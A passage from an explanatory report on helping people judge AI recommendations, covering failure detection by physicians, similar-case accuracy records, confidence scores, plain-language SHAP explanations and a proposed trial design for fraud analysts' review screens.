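Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Real failures may be slower or less obvious than this one, which also involved a deliberate mismatch between sound and picture in the last block. But doctors in a hospital would have more information about the patient.

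A first judgement also doesn't tell an expert who is right when she and the AI disagree.

### The model's record on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 people that tested five ways of telling users how well an AI performs. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on past cases like the current one did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

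Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. A hospital that asked its doctors only whether a display helped them understand the AI could therefore reject a display that improved their decisions. Gurney and colleagues use the results to make recommendations for doctors, but their summary doesn't say that the participants were doctors.

A model's record on similar cases can matter more than its overall accuracy. Suppose a fraud model is right on 80% of all payments, but was right on only 24 of the 50 past payments most like the one on the screen. Over all payments, an analyst improves on the model only if she overrules its wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of its right ones. Among payments like this one, that ratio only has to exceed 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92. She therefore has much more reason to look for an error here than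 she would if she knew only the overall accuracy.

The record needs enough cases to be informative. If the model was right in 24 of 50 similar cases, its true accuracy on such payments could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 62%. With only five cases, the range would be too wide to guide a decision. The system also has to find cases that are similar in relevant ways and have known outcomes. An employment service has to wait a year for outcomes, and a retailer may never learn whether a payment it declined was legitimate. A new fault won't show up in the record until enough outcomes have arrived.

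The model's own probability is easier to display, but it helps only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. On the logic questions in the student experiment, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and participants who saw these probabilities did no better than those who saw only the prediction.

On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more useful for deciding when to involve a person. The researchers calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its most probable option was far enough ahead of the second, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. Harmful overrides would have fallen from 29 to 6 and productive ones only from 30 to 25, raising accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. This calculation was made afterwards on the same participants' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new data.

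Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people can also judge a recommendation better if they know what information went into it. This knowledge reduced a bias described in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. In three experiments on demand forecasting, participants tended to give an algorithm's forecast the same weight whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

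### Putting SHAP values into plain language

A language model can also translate SHAP values into words instead of inventing its own reasons. In a study by Martens and colleagues, described by Marusich and colleagues, lay users found stories based on SHAP values more convincing than the SHAP explanations alone in 93% of cases. The stories tended to improve users' understanding of the model but did not change how often they agreed with it. Among professionals in the blood-ordering experiment, adding a clinical interpretation to SHAP values did raise acceptance, but whether it improved decisions is unknown.

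In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, software recommended settings for a machine that crushes ore between two rollers, and a language model turned approximate SHAP values into an explanation of why the settings had changed. Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine gave informal feedback on these explanations.

The experts generally found the explanations helpful and accurate, but they did not find the raw SHAP values useful. One said the section explaining the values wasn't clear to "someone with no background in SHAP". The experts wanted a one-sentence summary first, then the details in familiar units and rounded numbers, such as "165 bar" instead of "166.8 bar".

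The revised explanations still presented each recommendation as a sum of contributions, as SHAP does. In one example, the software recommended lowering the pressure by 3 bar. The explanation attributed a reduction of about 3.5 bar to a coarser product target and an increase of about 0.5 bar to coarser ore. An engineer can follow that sum without knowing what a SHAP value is.

This feedback is about how clear the explanations were, and nobody measured whether the experts made better decisions. The experts also tended to skip the details and go straight to the recommendation. A summary at the top saves time, but it may encourage people to stop reading before they reach the detail that would reveal an error.

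### A display to test

These findings suggest that the display for the fraud analyst reviewing the payment with mismatched addresses and a new device could begin with text such as "This payment has an estimated fraud risk of 50%, compared with 20% for the average payment. The system recommends declining it." The SHAP values would follow in the same units, with 18 percentage points from the address mismatch and 12 from the new device.

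The table lists the parts of the display. Nobody has tested them in combination.

| Part of the display | Why include it | What is still untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and risk in plain units | The process engineers wanted the answer first | Whether it improves overrides |
| Results for the 50 most similar past payments | Such information improved decisions in the study by Gurney and colleagues | Its effect on fraud analysts and alongside SHAP values |
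| Largest SHAP values in both directions, with a total for the rest | Seeing reasons made loan evaluators' overrides more selective | Whether SHAP values have the same effect |
| Important facts the model lacks, such as a recent house move | Knowing an algorithm's inputs helped people decide when to deviate from it | Its effect on fraud analysts and alongside SHAP values |
| A button for reporting a suspicious feature | Overruling one payment leaves a fault in the model | Whether analysts would find real faults |

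The display would leave out any paragraph that argues for the recommendation, because such text can increase agreement with wrong answers. The employment counsellors saw only supporting evidence for high-risk predictions, so the display would show SHAP values both for and against the recommendation. In everyday use, it would not require analysts to make their own judgement first, since the heart-sound experiment found no benefit from this.

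### How to test it

A retailer could randomly assign each analyst to one of four screens:

- the prediction only
- the prediction with SHAP values
- the prediction with the record on similar payments and the list of missing facts
- the prediction with all of these

This design would separate the effect of SHAP values from the effect of the reliability information. Each analyst would use only one screen, so that habits from one display don't carry over to another. On each screen, half of the analysts could record a decision before seeing the recommendation, and the other half would see the recommendation immediately, as they would at work.

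Suppose each analyst reviews 100 past payments with known outcomes, and the model is wrong on 20 of them. The main results would be the share of the 20 wrong recommendations that the analyst overrules and the share of the 80 correct ones that the analyst overrules. The retailer should also weight each override by its cost.

Such a trial would need far more analysts than the three in the earlier fraud experiments. Suppose SHAP values raise the share of wrong recommendations that analysts overrule from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance threshold, the trial would need about 390 wrong recommendations with SHAP values and 390 without, which would take about 40 analysts in total. Decisions by the same analyst tend to resemble each other, and even a weak correlation of 0.05 would raise the number of analysts to about 76. Testing whether the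 two additions strengthen or weaken each other would take about four times as many analysts for an effect of the same size.

A separate round could test whether analysts can find a fault in the model. Half would work with a sound model and half with a copy that gives one feature far too much weight. All of them would report any fault they found.

The retailer should keep checking after the trial, as analysts get used to the display. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes mixing known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and measuring how many they catch. This is an adviser's untested opinion, and the retailer would have to intercept the planted errors before they affected customers. Schlicker and colleagues say that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect a failing model, because they can monitor its results across many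 patients.
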